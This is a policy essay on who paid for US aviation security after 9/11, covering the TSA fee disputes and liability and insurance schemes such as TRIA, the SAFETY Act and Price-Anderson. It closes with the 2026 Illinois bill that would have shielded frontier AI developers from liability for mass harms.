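The airlines had the money and connections to press their case. Public Citizen calculated that the nine largest carriers and their trade group, the Air Transport Association, spent $62.9 million on federal lobbying between 1997 and 2000. In 2000 they employed 210 lobbyists, 108 of whom had worked for the federal government, including ten former members of Congress. These totals cover lobbying on all issues, including security, so they measure the industry's access better than its effort on any one rule.

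In *Adaptation*, the section of its final report on the FAA, the 9/11 Commission accepted Mead's view that airline pressure to control costs had weakened security. A longtime FAA security official told the commission that the airlines' approach to security rules was to "decry, deny and delay". The official thought they behaved better on safety, where they understood their own interest. *FAA, Airlines Stalled Major Security Plans*, a Los Angeles Times report (Pasternak, 2001), also blamed the airlines' lobbying, along with federal bureaucracy.

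### The airlines' defence

The industry argued that protecting airliners from terrorists was the government's duty, because terrorists attacked them as symbols of the United States. Carol Hallett, president of the Air Transport Association, told the Gore Commission in 1996 that airlines and airports carrying out security measures were only sharing in a government responsibility. She also said the threat did not call for radical change.

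Many people outside the industry accepted the first point. The Gore Commission recommended that the government treat aviation security as a national security issue and spend about $100 million a year on equipment. Most members of an FAA advisory group went further and wanted the government to pay the full cost of a stronger system from general taxes, which they estimated at $9.9 billion over ten years.

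The White House budget office dissented. It saw no difference between security and the other costs of running an airline "in modern society", and cited a federal policy that people who get a special benefit from a government service should pay for it. It also warned that nobody would control costs if the users did not pay them. The FAA considered a ticket surcharge as a compromise and calculated that $2 per boarding would have raised about $1.2 billion in 1997. It recommended no change because the parties could not agree on who should pay.

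The airlines' second defence is that the measures they resisted might not have stopped the hijackings. Bag matching would have done nothing, because the hijackers boarded their flights. American Airlines did hold back the bags of two Flight 77 hijackers until the men were on the plane. Better screeners might have noticed more, but the rules let passengers carry knives with blades under four inches, and screeners who found one usually gave it back. A 1993 proposal to ban all knives had failed, partly because extra alarms would have lengthened checkpoint queues. The evidence that airlines resisted spending on security is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their resistance let the attacks happen.

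### The two fees in the Security Act

The airlines had asked for the federal takeover of screening, but the screening companies, which stood to lose the work, fought it. According to Mother Jones' *Airline Insecurity* (2002), a lobbyist named Quinn told a press conference that it would be "a huge mistake" to take business away from firms like Argenbright, one of the largest.

The Security Act gave the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) two sources of income besides taxes. The first was a passenger fee of $2.50 per flight, up to $5.00 for a one-way trip, which airlines added to the ticket price and passed on to TSA. The second was a fee on the airlines, to help pay for security costs that the passenger fee did not cover.

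Congress capped the total airline fee at what the industry had paid to screen passengers and property in 2000, the last full year before the attacks. Airlines were meant to keep paying what they had paid before, while passengers and taxpayers covered the cost of any improvements. Until 2004, each airline's fee also could not exceed its own spending in 2000. After that, TSA could divide the total another way, such as by market share.

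Nobody had a reliable record of what the airlines had spent on screening, so TSA asked them. Its rule (TSA 2002) required each airline to list its costs on a form by 18 May 2002, and TSA generally charged each one the amount it listed. Suppose an airline had spent $50 million on screening in 2000 but found a way to justify reporting only $35 million. It would save $15 million every year. If a government charged frontier AI developers based on their own reports of past safety spending, they would have the same incentive to underreport.

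TSA asked the airlines for audits, but many replied that their records were too poor for an auditor to approve without reservations. TSA then offered to accept a qualified opinion (one with reservations) if the airline also sent in the auditor's working papers.

### How much screening had cost

Before the fee existed, the airlines had given much higher figures. On 22 August 2001, the Air Transport Association told GAO that federal security requirements cost the industry nearly $1 billion a year. Delta's chief executive repeated the figure to Congress eight days after the attacks, while the airlines were asking for aid. TSA used these statements to forecast that the airlines' screening costs would be $750 million. The airlines reported a total of $319 million on their forms.

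In April 2004 a spokesman for the White House budget office told The Washington Times (2004) that every budget since the law passed had counted on $750 million from the airlines. They were paying about $315 million, which left the government more than $400 million short each year. Congress ordered GAO to work out the true figure.

GAO's *Aviation Fees* (2005) put the cost at $448 million, with a margin of about $23 million either way:

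| Cost in 2000 | Airlines reported | GAO estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Screening contractors and staff | $293 million | $334 million |
| Charges from airports | $5 million | $80 million |
| Airlines' internal costs | $21 million | $34 million |
| Total | $319 million | $448 million |

More than half of the difference came from airport charges, mainly for the police who stood by at checkpoints and the space the checkpoints occupied. Airlines paid for these through their general airport bills, so they could have missed some of them by honest mistake. But a 2006 report by Homeland Security's inspector general, *Review of the TSA Collection of Aviation Security Service Fees*, described serious problems with the accuracy and reliability of the forms as a whole. It noted that airlines had put $9.2 million of costs in footnotes instead of including them in their totals.

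The Air Transport Association said its $1 billion figure was a "best guess" from a handful of airlines and covered all kinds of security, not just screening. GAO found no documents to support the figure. Its own estimate was well under half as much, so the airlines were probably right that the early figure was a poor guide to screening costs. But they had given Congress the high figure when they wanted help, then gave TSA a low one when it was about to bill them.

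### The airlines in court

TSA used GAO's work to raise the fee. TSA calculated the industry's average screening cost per passenger and applied that average to every airline that had reported a lower cost without an adequate audit. Twenty-two airlines, facing about $98 million a year in extra charges, challenged the increase in the federal appeals court in Washington.

The airlines won on one point. GAO had counted the cost of screening everyone who went through a checkpoint, including people meeting relatives or seeing them off. Williams (2009), in *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Transportation Security Administration*, held that the statute's phrase "passengers and property" did not cover these visitors. TSA had argued that excluding them would give the airlines a windfall because the government now bore the cost of screening them, but airports had barred visitors from the gates since the attacks,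 so the government had no such cost. The judge rejected the airlines' other joint objections, including their complaint about TSA's use of an industry average, which airlines with poor records were badly placed to make.

TSA then had to subtract the cost of screening visitors. Its consultants estimated that passengers accounted for 61 percent of individual screenings. They cut the total by less than 39 percent, because a checkpoint needs much the same staff and machines however many people walk through it, and arrived at $420 million. The airlines' consultants arrived at $305 million.

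Much of the $115 million difference between TSA and the airlines depended on how many people had gone through checkpoints in 2000. TSA's consultants said 865.5 million, while the airlines preferred a Department of Transportation figure of 1.812 billion. Both sides agreed that 527 million were passengers, so the larger total implied more visitors and a smaller share of the cost for passengers.

Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote the 2–1 decision for TSA in *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Transportation Security Administration* (2011). He pointed out that the department had got its 1.812 billion figure from the airlines, which had supplied it before the attacks, when a heavy screening burden was an argument for federal money or lighter rules. "Shaky numbers in, shaky numbers out," he wrote. Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented because TSA had never explained why it preferred the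 lower count. Her criticism of the agency's reasoning was fair, but it didn't make the airlines' number more reliable.

### The laws of 2003 and 2013

While the airlines were disputing the size of their fee, they were also asking Congress for relief from both fees. They got it in April 2003, soon after the invasion of Iraq, in the *Emergency Wartime Supplemental Appropriations Act*. Congress repaid airlines for security fees they had already sent to the government, most of which had come from passengers. It also suspended both fees (D.C. Circuit, 2009). The suspension lasted four months, during which the fees would have raised about $700 million at TSA's 2004 collection rate.

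Suspending the passenger fee helps airlines as well as passengers. If a customer is willing to pay $205 for a flight, including a $5 fee, the airline can raise its fare from $200 to $205 during the suspension without losing the sale.

The lasting change came with the *Bipartisan Budget Act* of 2013. Congress abolished the airline fee and, as the D.C. Circuit (2015) recounted, reset the passenger fee to $5.60 for each one-way trip, however many flights it involved. Take a passenger who flies from Boston to Seattle and changes planes in Chicago. Under the old rule the fee was 2 × $2.50 = $5.00, and under the new one it is $5.60. On a non-stop flight the passenger used to pay for one boarding, and the fee more than doubled:

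| One-way trip | Old fee | New fee | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stop | $2.50 | $5.60 | 124% |
| One change of plane | $5.00 | $5.60 | 12% |
| Two changes of plane | $5.00 | $5.60 | 12% |

A round trip costs twice as much, so someone who flies non-stop both ways now pays $11.20 instead of $5.00.

The shift in security costs from airlines to passengers was probably smaller than it looks. Airlines could recover some of the old fee through higher fares, and a higher passenger fee drives away some customers. But the airlines still had good reason to prefer the new arrangement, because a fixed yearly charge doesn't change the cost of carrying one more passenger and is therefore harder to pass on than a fee on each ticket.

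### Where the passenger fee goes

The 2013 law that raised the passenger fee sends part of the money to the Treasury to reduce the federal deficit instead of spending it on screening. The yearly amounts rise from $1.32 billion in 2018 to $1.64 billion in 2026, with a dip in 2024, according to the legal summary site PolicyRisk. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the total since 2014 at roughly $15 billion.

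Airlines and airports have campaigned together to end this. In May 2026 members of the committee introduced the SAFEGUARDS Act, which would reserve the fee for aviation security. Airlines for America, formerly the Air Transport Association, backed it in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Strong, the bill's lead sponsor, and asked for the money to go into newer screening and baggage equipment. American Airlines also supported the bill. Chris McLaughlin, who runs Dallas Fort Worth International Airport, called the current arrangement "disheartening", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *SAFEGUARDS Act Garners Widespread Aviation Industry Support* (2026).

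The committee approved the bill on 24 June, and the full House later debated it. The bill may do less than its supporters suggest. AAAE's *House Homeland Security Committee Advances Aviation Security Related Bills* (2026), a bulletin from the airport executives' association, describes the passage against diversion as a "sense of Congress", which is a non-binding statement of opinion. The diversion is also due to end in 2027 under existing law. AAAE's *House FY27 DHS Appropriations Report Released* reported that House members who write the homeland security budget have said Congress should not extend it.

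Airports Council International-North America's *Airports Support SAFEGUARDS Act to Strengthen Aviation Security* (2026) argues that travellers pay twice, through the fee and through the taxes that support TSA. This argument is weak given TSA's budget. According to AAAE's *Appropriations Leaders Unveil Final FY26 DOT/FAA and DHS/TSA/CBP Spending Bills*, Congress gave TSA $11.5 billion for 2026, of which $8 billion came from general funds after counting fees, nearly five times the passenger fee revenue diverted to the Treasury. If all the diverted money had gone to TSA and its budget had stayed the same, taxpayers would still have paid about 55 percent of that budget. The airports have a better case if the diversion leads Congress to buy less equipment, since TSA does not expect to finish installing some of its new machines until the 2040s.

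In a smaller dispute, TSA says it may keep the security fee paid by people who later cancel their tickets. Spirit Airlines (2026) argued in a brief to a federal appeals court that someone who never flies never becomes a passenger and never uses the screening. Airlines for America (2026) supported Spirit. In April 2026, another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit (2026), denied a petition against TSA in a separate case over the passenger fee.

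### Whether airlines should have paid more

In 2004, when passengers and airlines each paid a security fee, aviation security cost the government $3.7 billion, according to GAO. Passengers paid about $1.8 billion of that, taxpayers paid $1.6 billion, and the airlines paid $319 million, or 9 percent. In 2026 the airlines pay no fee of their own, and general funds cover about 70 percent of TSA's budget, though that budget includes some work outside aviation.

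After the attacks, the airlines accepted federal screeners and far stricter checks, and their trade group now lobbies for better screening machines. They accepted rules they had called unaffordable in the 1990s once other people were paying. Their fight was over who would pay, and they won most of what they wanted.

There is still a serious case for public funding. Most of the people who died on 11 September were not on the planes, and people who never fly are safer when planes cannot be hijacked. Governments do not normally charge the targets of enemy attacks for their defence. There was also a practical reason to take screening away from the airlines. They had bought cheap screening for decades, and most of the benefit of better screening would have gone to others. On the other hand, airlines and their passengers gain the most from secure flights, and few people would fly if flights were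 not secure. Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey saw merit in both views. In 1996 he proposed a surcharge of up to $4 on each round trip or a transfer from the defence budget.

The public-duty argument can justify having taxpayers pay the extra cost of security after 2001. It does little to excuse the low figures on the airlines' forms, because Congress had asked the airlines only to keep paying what they already paid. The limit on those payments stayed at the 2000 level in dollars while inflation reduced its value and TSA's costs rose.

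Public funding also left the airlines dependent on Congress. When TSA's funding lapsed in early 2026, people in airport queues asked why the fee on their tickets could not pay the screeners. PolitiFact explained that federal law did not allow this use of the fee.

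## Government cover for the next attack

While the airlines were arguing over who should pay to prevent another attack, Congress was promising that the government would pay for part of the damage if one happened. A company that knows in advance that it will pay for only a small part of any damage has less reason to spend money on preventing it. The cap on the airlines' liability for 11 September could not have had this effect, because Congress passed it after the planes had crashed.

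### How a cap changes the case for precautions

Suppose a company, which could be an airline or a frontier AI developer, faces a disaster that has probability p of happening in any year and would do harm H. The company has assets A, and a liability cap limits what it can owe to C. If it has to pay whenever the disaster happens, then:

expected liability per year = p × (the smallest of H, A and C)

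Assets matter because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages that a court might order. Take a probability of 1 percent, harm of $40 billion, assets of $10 billion and a cap of $1.5 billion:

- The expected harm is 1% × $40 billion = $400 million.
- Without the cap, the company's expected liability is 1% × $10 billion = $100 million.
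- With the cap, it is 1% × $1.5 billion = $15 million.

Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk. It would prevent $200 million of harm in an average year, but it would save the company only $50 million without the cap and $7.5 million with it. If the measure cost $20 million a year, a company that looked only at its legal bills would buy it without the cap but not with it. If it cost $100 million, the company would refuse it either way, even though the benefit to everyone would be twice the cost. The company's limited assets already give it too little financial reason to spend on safety, and the cap reduces that reason further.

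An indemnity that started at $1.5 billion would weaken the company's incentive exactly as much as the cap would, even though victims could recover everything.

A cap passed after a disaster can also affect precautions if companies expect it. If the company in the example has no cap but sees an even chance that Congress would grant one afterwards, its expected liability falls from $100 million to $57.5 million. The 2001 rescue could have made the airlines careless beforehand only if they expected it, but it gave other companies a reason to expect a similar rescue.

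The model leaves out several things that make companies careful. Customers may leave a company after a disaster, as passengers did in September 2001, and regulators can shut it down. Insurers can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, so it may pay for its risks every year, although a cap reduces the insurance it needs. The model also assumes the company always has to pay. Under a negligence rule, a careful company owes nothing, so meeting the legal standard would save it the whole $100 million or $15 million, not just half.

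The airlines' history suggests that the threat of lawsuits is a weak incentive when disasters are rare. They had no liability cap like this before September 2001, and they still hired the cheapest screeners.

Congress has divided the cost of a future disaster in very different ways:

| Scheme | Who pays first | Who pays after that |
|---|---|---|
| Section 201 of the Stabilization Act | The airline, up to $100 million | The government |
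| Federal war-risk insurance | The government, from airlines' premiums | The government, from taxes |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | Private insurers | Mostly the government, which can recover money from businesses with insurance |
| SAFETY Act | The seller of the technology, up to a cap | Nobody, so victims bear the rest |
| Price-Anderson Act | The nuclear plant's insurers, then all reactor owners | Whoever Congress chooses |

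### Cover for the airlines

Section 408 of the Stabilization Act capped the airlines' liability for 11 September, and Section 201 covered attacks in the following 180 days. If terrorists attacked an airline, the Secretary of Transportation could certify it as a victim and limit what it owed to third parties to $100 million. The government would owe anything above that, and nobody could win punitive damages. The Congressional Research Service read "third parties" as people other than passengers, so an airline would still have faced its passengers' claims in full.

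The limit applied only if the Secretary granted it after considering the facts of each attack, and the Secretary could have refused to protect an airline that had been reckless. But Congress did not list any precautions an airline had to take to qualify. The Stabilization Act also let the Secretary repay airlines for increases in their insurance premiums since the week before the September 11 attacks, and extend the protection to their suppliers and contractors.

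Congress extended the original 180 days to 13 years. The list of amendments in OpenJurist's *49 U.S.C. § 44303* shows more than two dozen extensions, including six in 2010, before the limit ended on 11 December 2014. In 2003 Congress also let the Secretary protect aircraft manufacturers.

Federal war-risk insurance lasted just as long. War-risk policies cover terrorism, hijacking and sabotage as well as war, and airlines generally cannot fly without them because lenders and aircraft lessors require them. The policies traditionally let insurers cancel or change the cover at seven days' notice, so airlines lost their cover for harm to third parties soon after the attacks.

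The government had insured aircraft against war risks since 1951 but had rarely charged for it. In the 1990s, more than 99 percent of the policies were free cover for military charter flights. It did charge after Palestinian militants hijacked and destroyed several airliners in September 1970. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance* reports that the price was 20 cents per $100 of cover, twice the commercial price before the hijackings. The need for federal help faded after courts ruled that Pan Am's ordinary policy covered its destroyed jumbo jet, because the small group that had hijacked it was not waging war.

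The Homeland Security Act of 2002 made the government's insurance more generous. It extended cover to aircraft, passengers and crew, and limited the premium to twice what each airline had been paying the government for third-party cover in June 2002. The policies had no deductible, so the government would pay for losses from the first dollar up to each policy's limit.

In January 2014 the programme insured 44 airlines, which carried 99 percent of US airline traffic. They paid $163 million in premiums in the 2013 financial year, for cover of up to $68 billion in total. The premiums went into a fund that had grown to about $2.2 billion by July 2014. The 2001 attacks had cost $5.6 billion, adjusted for inflation, in destroyed aircraft and liability, so taxpayers would have had to cover most of a similar loss.

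By September 2014 the fund had paid only three claims since the attacks, totaling about $10 million. One was for an attempted bombing on a Northwest flight on Christmas Day 2009, and another was for a cargo plane apparently hit by gunfire over Afghanistan. The third, for $9.6 million, was for a theft in 2012. A SkyWest employee wanted over a killing took an unattended plane at night, drove it through an airport fence, hit the terminal and some parked cars, and then killed himself. The FAA at first thought its insurance did not cover the theft, but its lawyers decided it did.

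Full cover of this kind creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A deductible would have made SkyWest pay part of the bill for a plane it had left unattended. But federal officers were screening passengers by then, so the airlines controlled less of the risk than they had in 2001.

The airlines resisted attempts to make them carry more of the risk. Earlier budgets had proposed a $150 million deductible, and another plan would have moved 80 percent of the risk to private insurers by 2018. In April 2013 the airlines' trade group said such changes could cost its members hundreds of millions of dollars. A year later many of them dropped their federal policies because private insurers were offering more cover at lower prices. Seventeen airlines cancelled between April and August 2014, one of them because it had gone out of business. The airlines that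 kept federal cover carried about 4 percent of US traffic.

This weakens the airlines' claim that they could not afford private insurance, at least by 2014. It is also hard to reconcile with the FAA's view that its premiums were too low for the risk, since private insurers managed to compete with them. They may have managed this partly because their policies covered less. Private policies excluded nuclear attacks, for example, and capped payments for harm to third parties.

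The government kept the option of insuring airlines again. FAA's *Aviation Insurance* states that the main authority to sell war-risk policies expired on 11 December 2014, but that a separate authority to sell temporary ones has no end date.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Before September 2001, ordinary commercial insurance policies covered terrorism (Hemenway, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, 2026). After the attacks, insurers began to exclude it. *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the exclusions put construction projects on hold because their lenders required terrorism coverage.

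Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). It is a backstop, which means that the government commits itself to bear losses that private parties cannot. Insurers have to offer terrorism cover to businesses, which can choose whether to buy it. After a large attack, each insurer pays its customers and bears losses of up to 20 percent of its yearly premiums. The government then repays most of the rest. On the terms in force in 2014, the formula was:

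federal payment = 85% × (insurer's losses − 20% of its premiums)

An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1 billion in losses would have covered the first $200 million. The government would have paid $680 million of the remaining $800 million, leaving the insurer with $320 million in total losses. The government would have paid nothing unless insured losses from the attack reached $100 million. Congress has since lowered the government's share to 80 percent and raised that threshold to $200 million.

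Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. After an attack, the Treasury can recover money through a charge on commercial insurance policies, and it must do so for some sizes of loss. A shop in Ohio could therefore help cover losses from an attack in New York.

TRIA probably weakens precautions less than a liability cap does, because it protects insurers rather than the businesses they insure. The owner of a skyscraper still pays a premium, and the insurer, which would bear a large share of the loss, can charge more if the building has poor security. But the free federal cover makes insurance cheaper for the buildings that terrorists are most likely to attack, so their owners have less reason to reduce the risk.

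The programme has never had to pay a claim, according to the Office of Congressman Mike Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), but it has affected the insurance market. When it lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect at once. The Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* says this made terrorism cover effectively unavailable to businesses across the country. Crapo was promoting an extension, but the filings show that insurers had prepared to withdraw cover.

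Congress originally expected private insurers to cover terrorism risk without government help by the end of 2005. As that date approached, insurers said they could not. RAND's study of compensation for the 2001 attacks found that insurers had paid about half of the total. "What if the insurers weren't there the next time?" asked Lloyd Dixon, who co-wrote the study, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Rand Analysis Seen Boosting Argument for Extension of Federal Terrorism Backstop*.

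Congress has renewed TRIA four times, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). Private cover for airlines returned within 13 years, but private insurers still rely on TRIA after 24. This is probably partly because airlines paid for their federal insurance and could look for a better deal, whereas the government protects insurers free of charge, which no private company can undercut. Insurers may also be right that they could not cover the losses from a very large attack on a city.

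The programme is due to expire on 31 December 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to the end of 2034 (Roundtable Weekly (2026), in *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*). The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for an event to count as terrorism from $5 million to $10 million from 2029. The Senate passed its own seven-year extension on 28 September without a recorded objection (Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two versions set different thresholds, and the industry has campaigned for a single bill (Recamara (2026), in *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end*). The deadline already matters because insurers are writing policies and builders are planning projects that will run past it. An industry representative quoted in Carrier Management (2026) said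 some new cover had to allow for a possible lapse.

### The SAFETY Act

The fear of lawsuits can also keep a useful safety product off the market. A small company that makes bomb detectors might earn a few million dollars selling them to airports, but face billions in claims if one missed a bomb. The company might sensibly decide not to sell them.

Congress passed the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies (SAFETY) Act in 2002 to deal with this problem. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to approve an anti-terrorism product or service. MTLR's *Practicing SAFETY*, a law journal article, describes three levels of protection: designation, a version of designation for products still in testing, and certification. Designation caps what the seller owes to third parties after an act of terrorism, including a cyberattack. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Terrorism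 Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* explains that approval can limit or eliminate liability.

The seller must carry the amount of liability insurance the department requires, and its liability is capped at that amount. Congress provided no public money for losses above the cap.

A company therefore has to submit its product for review before an attack to get this protection, whereas section 201 required no such review of airlines. The review can improve safety if officials are strict and keep checking. Once the product is approved, the company has less to lose from a failure, as in the model.

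The best-known attempt to use the Act came from MGM Resorts, which had no approval of its own. In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel owned by MGM fired on a music festival below. MGM's security contractor for the festival, Contemporary Services Corporation, had SAFETY Act approval, and MGM argued that the contractor's protection extended to it. MGM sued survivors in federal courts in Nevada and California to establish this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018). Several football and baseball stadiums also had approvals by then.

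The obvious weakness in MGM's argument was that the department had not designated the shooting an act of terrorism. In ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*, lawyer Brian Finch said MGM was stretching the Act too far by asking judges to make that decision instead. MGM agreed in 2019 to pay victims up to $800 million, so the case provides little evidence of how well the Act would work after an attack that the government did call terrorism.

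### The Price-Anderson Act

The oldest of these schemes, the Price-Anderson Act, was written for nuclear accidents, not terrorism. Congress passed it in 1957 because private companies would not build nuclear power plants if a single accident could bankrupt them. The act caps what the industry owes for an accident but makes every reactor owner help to pay. Some people now want to copy parts of it for AI.

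Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the order of payment for a large commercial reactor:

1. The plant's own insurers pay the first $500 million. This is the most liability insurance that a plant can buy.
2. The owners of all 95 large reactors then pay up to $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a 5 percent surcharge.
3. If that is not enough, Congress decides whether anyone pays the rest, and where the money comes from.

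The first two layers come to about $16.3 billion:

$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) = $16.3 billion

Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. Collecting the full amount could therefore take about seven years, and some victims might have to wait for their money.

In return for the cap, owners accept responsibility for all damages courts award to the public, including any caused by a supplier's mistake. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences. Victims would then have a much easier case than the families who sued the airlines and had to prove negligence.

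The insurance is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025, or 22 cents per $100 of cover. No accident has yet required money from the pool. The largest payments, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

Pooling gives each owner a financial interest in the safety of everyone else's reactors, because one company's accident could cost all of them money. It does less to make an owner careful with its own reactors, because the company that caused the accident would pay no more into the pool per reactor than any other, about 1 percent of the total. But that company would also lose a very expensive power station, which is probably a stronger reason to be careful than its share of the damages.

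Supporters of the Act say that it guarantees compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Critics call it a subsidy, because reactor owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan is a strong example for the critics. It involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to press reports. The cap for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, so Congress would have to provide at least $42 billion more or leave victims without it. Victims could not claim on ordinary insurance, because all US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

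For companies that run the Department of Energy's own nuclear sites, the same law instead commits the government to paying all their liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, so they have almost nothing to fear from lawsuits. But the department can fine them for breaking safety rules even if nobody is hurt, and their directors and employees can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations.

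## The Illinois bill to exempt AI developers from liability for mass harm

When Congress limited companies' liability for future disasters, it usually left the company, its insurers or the government to pay for at least part of the damage. In February 2026 an Illinois state senator proposed a rule more generous to AI developers. If a model helped someone kill hundreds of people, the frontier developer that made it would owe the victims nothing, as long as it had published certain safety documents and had not caused the deaths intentionally or recklessly. The bill never came to a vote, and Illinois passed a law requiring safety audits instead.

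### Which harms the bill covered

Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February. It applied to anyone who had trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. That probably included OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

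The immunity was for "critical harms". A harm had to reach a certain size, which was either the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to happen in one of two ways:

- someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model acted with no meaningful human intervention, and a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime.

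Some news reports, including *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), listed weapons as an alternative to the casualty and damage figures. The bill's text required both, so a developer would have had no immunity for a gas attack that injured 20 people and did little damage.

The bill clearly covered a large biological attack, but a bombing with ordinary explosives is harder to classify. The second category included aiding a crime only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention, and a bomber who asks the model for instructions is arguably intervening throughout. The developer would have been closer to immunity if hackers gave an AI agent a target and left it to work alone than if they directed each step.

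The size requirement also meant that a careless developer whose model helped someone poison 99 people could have owed damages to all of them, but would have owed nothing if there had been one more victim. This would have given the developer a reason to argue in court that the attack was worse than the victims claimed.

### What a developer had to do

Under the bill, a developer would lose the immunity if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, which is much harder to prove than negligence. The families who sued the airlines after 11 September were trying to prove negligence, so a rule like this would have defeated most of their claims.

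The developer also had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol had to summarise seven subjects, including how the developer tested for critical harms, what level of risk would make it act, and how it protected unreleased models from theft. The transparency report had to summarise the test results and what the developer had done about any risks.

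These conditions were easy to meet. The bill set no minimum standard for the tests or safeguards. A developer had to state "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could say it would use none. It could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information, and nobody had to audit what remained. It had to describe how it would monitor a model after release, but the duty to follow the protocol seems to have covered only the period before release. A developer that neglected that monitoring might have kept its immunity, unless the neglect was reckless.

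Developers could skip the documents for a new model if they did not reasonably foresee that it would differ materially in abilities or risks from one they had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency test its models. Lying to the state about a federal agreement would have violated the act, but the bill set no penalty.

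Developers that complied with a substantially similar law in another state would have complied with the Illinois act too. California's SB 53, which has similar publication rules, took effect in January 2026, so the largest companies could probably have gained immunity in Illinois with documents California already required.

The act, including its immunity, would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for developers. As a state law, it also would probably not have protected a developer from claims over an attack in New York. In 2001, by contrast, Congress could limit the airlines' liability nationwide.

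### OpenAI and Anthropic on opposite sides

OpenAI had sought something like the bill's alternative routes before. In August 2025, its head of global affairs wrote to California's governor asking the state to recognise international and federal AI safety frameworks as a way to comply with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Cunningham called SB 3444 "an initiative of OpenAI", according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

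Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site relaying Wired's report of 9 April, says she warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and wanted state laws to lead towards a federal system. A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

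Anthropic publicly opposed the bill, SB 3444, within days. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" in a statement quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children. SB 3444 would have protected Anthropic too, so the company was acting against its own narrow legal interest, though it also had a reputation for safety to maintain.

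Legal scholars mostly criticized the standard of fault. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that when a company does something highly dangerous, the law typically holds it responsible for the harm regardless of its state of mind. SB 3444 would have done the opposite for AI by requiring recklessness, a higher standard of fault than negligence. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

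Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested making developers carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, which was campaigning for stricter rules, cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois residents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. People might have answered differently if the question had mentioned the bill's conditions.

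OpenAI publicly argued for consistent rules, which do not require immunity. The SAFETY Act was based on the concern that fear of ruinous lawsuits can keep a useful product off the market. That argument would have been more relevant to immunity, but OpenAI and its competitors were already selling frontier models without this protection. The SAFETY Act also requires sellers to submit their products for official review and carry insurance, and SB 3444 required neither.

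By 14 April even Cunningham was retreating. He told Politico that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include "sweeping liability relief" and that Illinois would still hold companies responsible for negligence.

### OpenAI's written statement in May

In May, Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate written testimony, which Transformer obtained. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," she wrote. A safe harbour is legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it would help align state and national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbour for an endorsement.

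This explanation is only partly convincing. OpenAI had been asking for uniform rules since at least the previous August, and the reported parts of Niedermeyer's April testimony were about uniformity. But the immunity was the bill's main provision, and publishing the safety documents was mostly a way to qualify for it. The sponsor had credited OpenAI with the idea for the bill, and the company's April statement praised the approach without reservation. By the time OpenAI disowned the safe harbour, Cunningham had already predicted that it would not survive in its original form, so the company gave up little.

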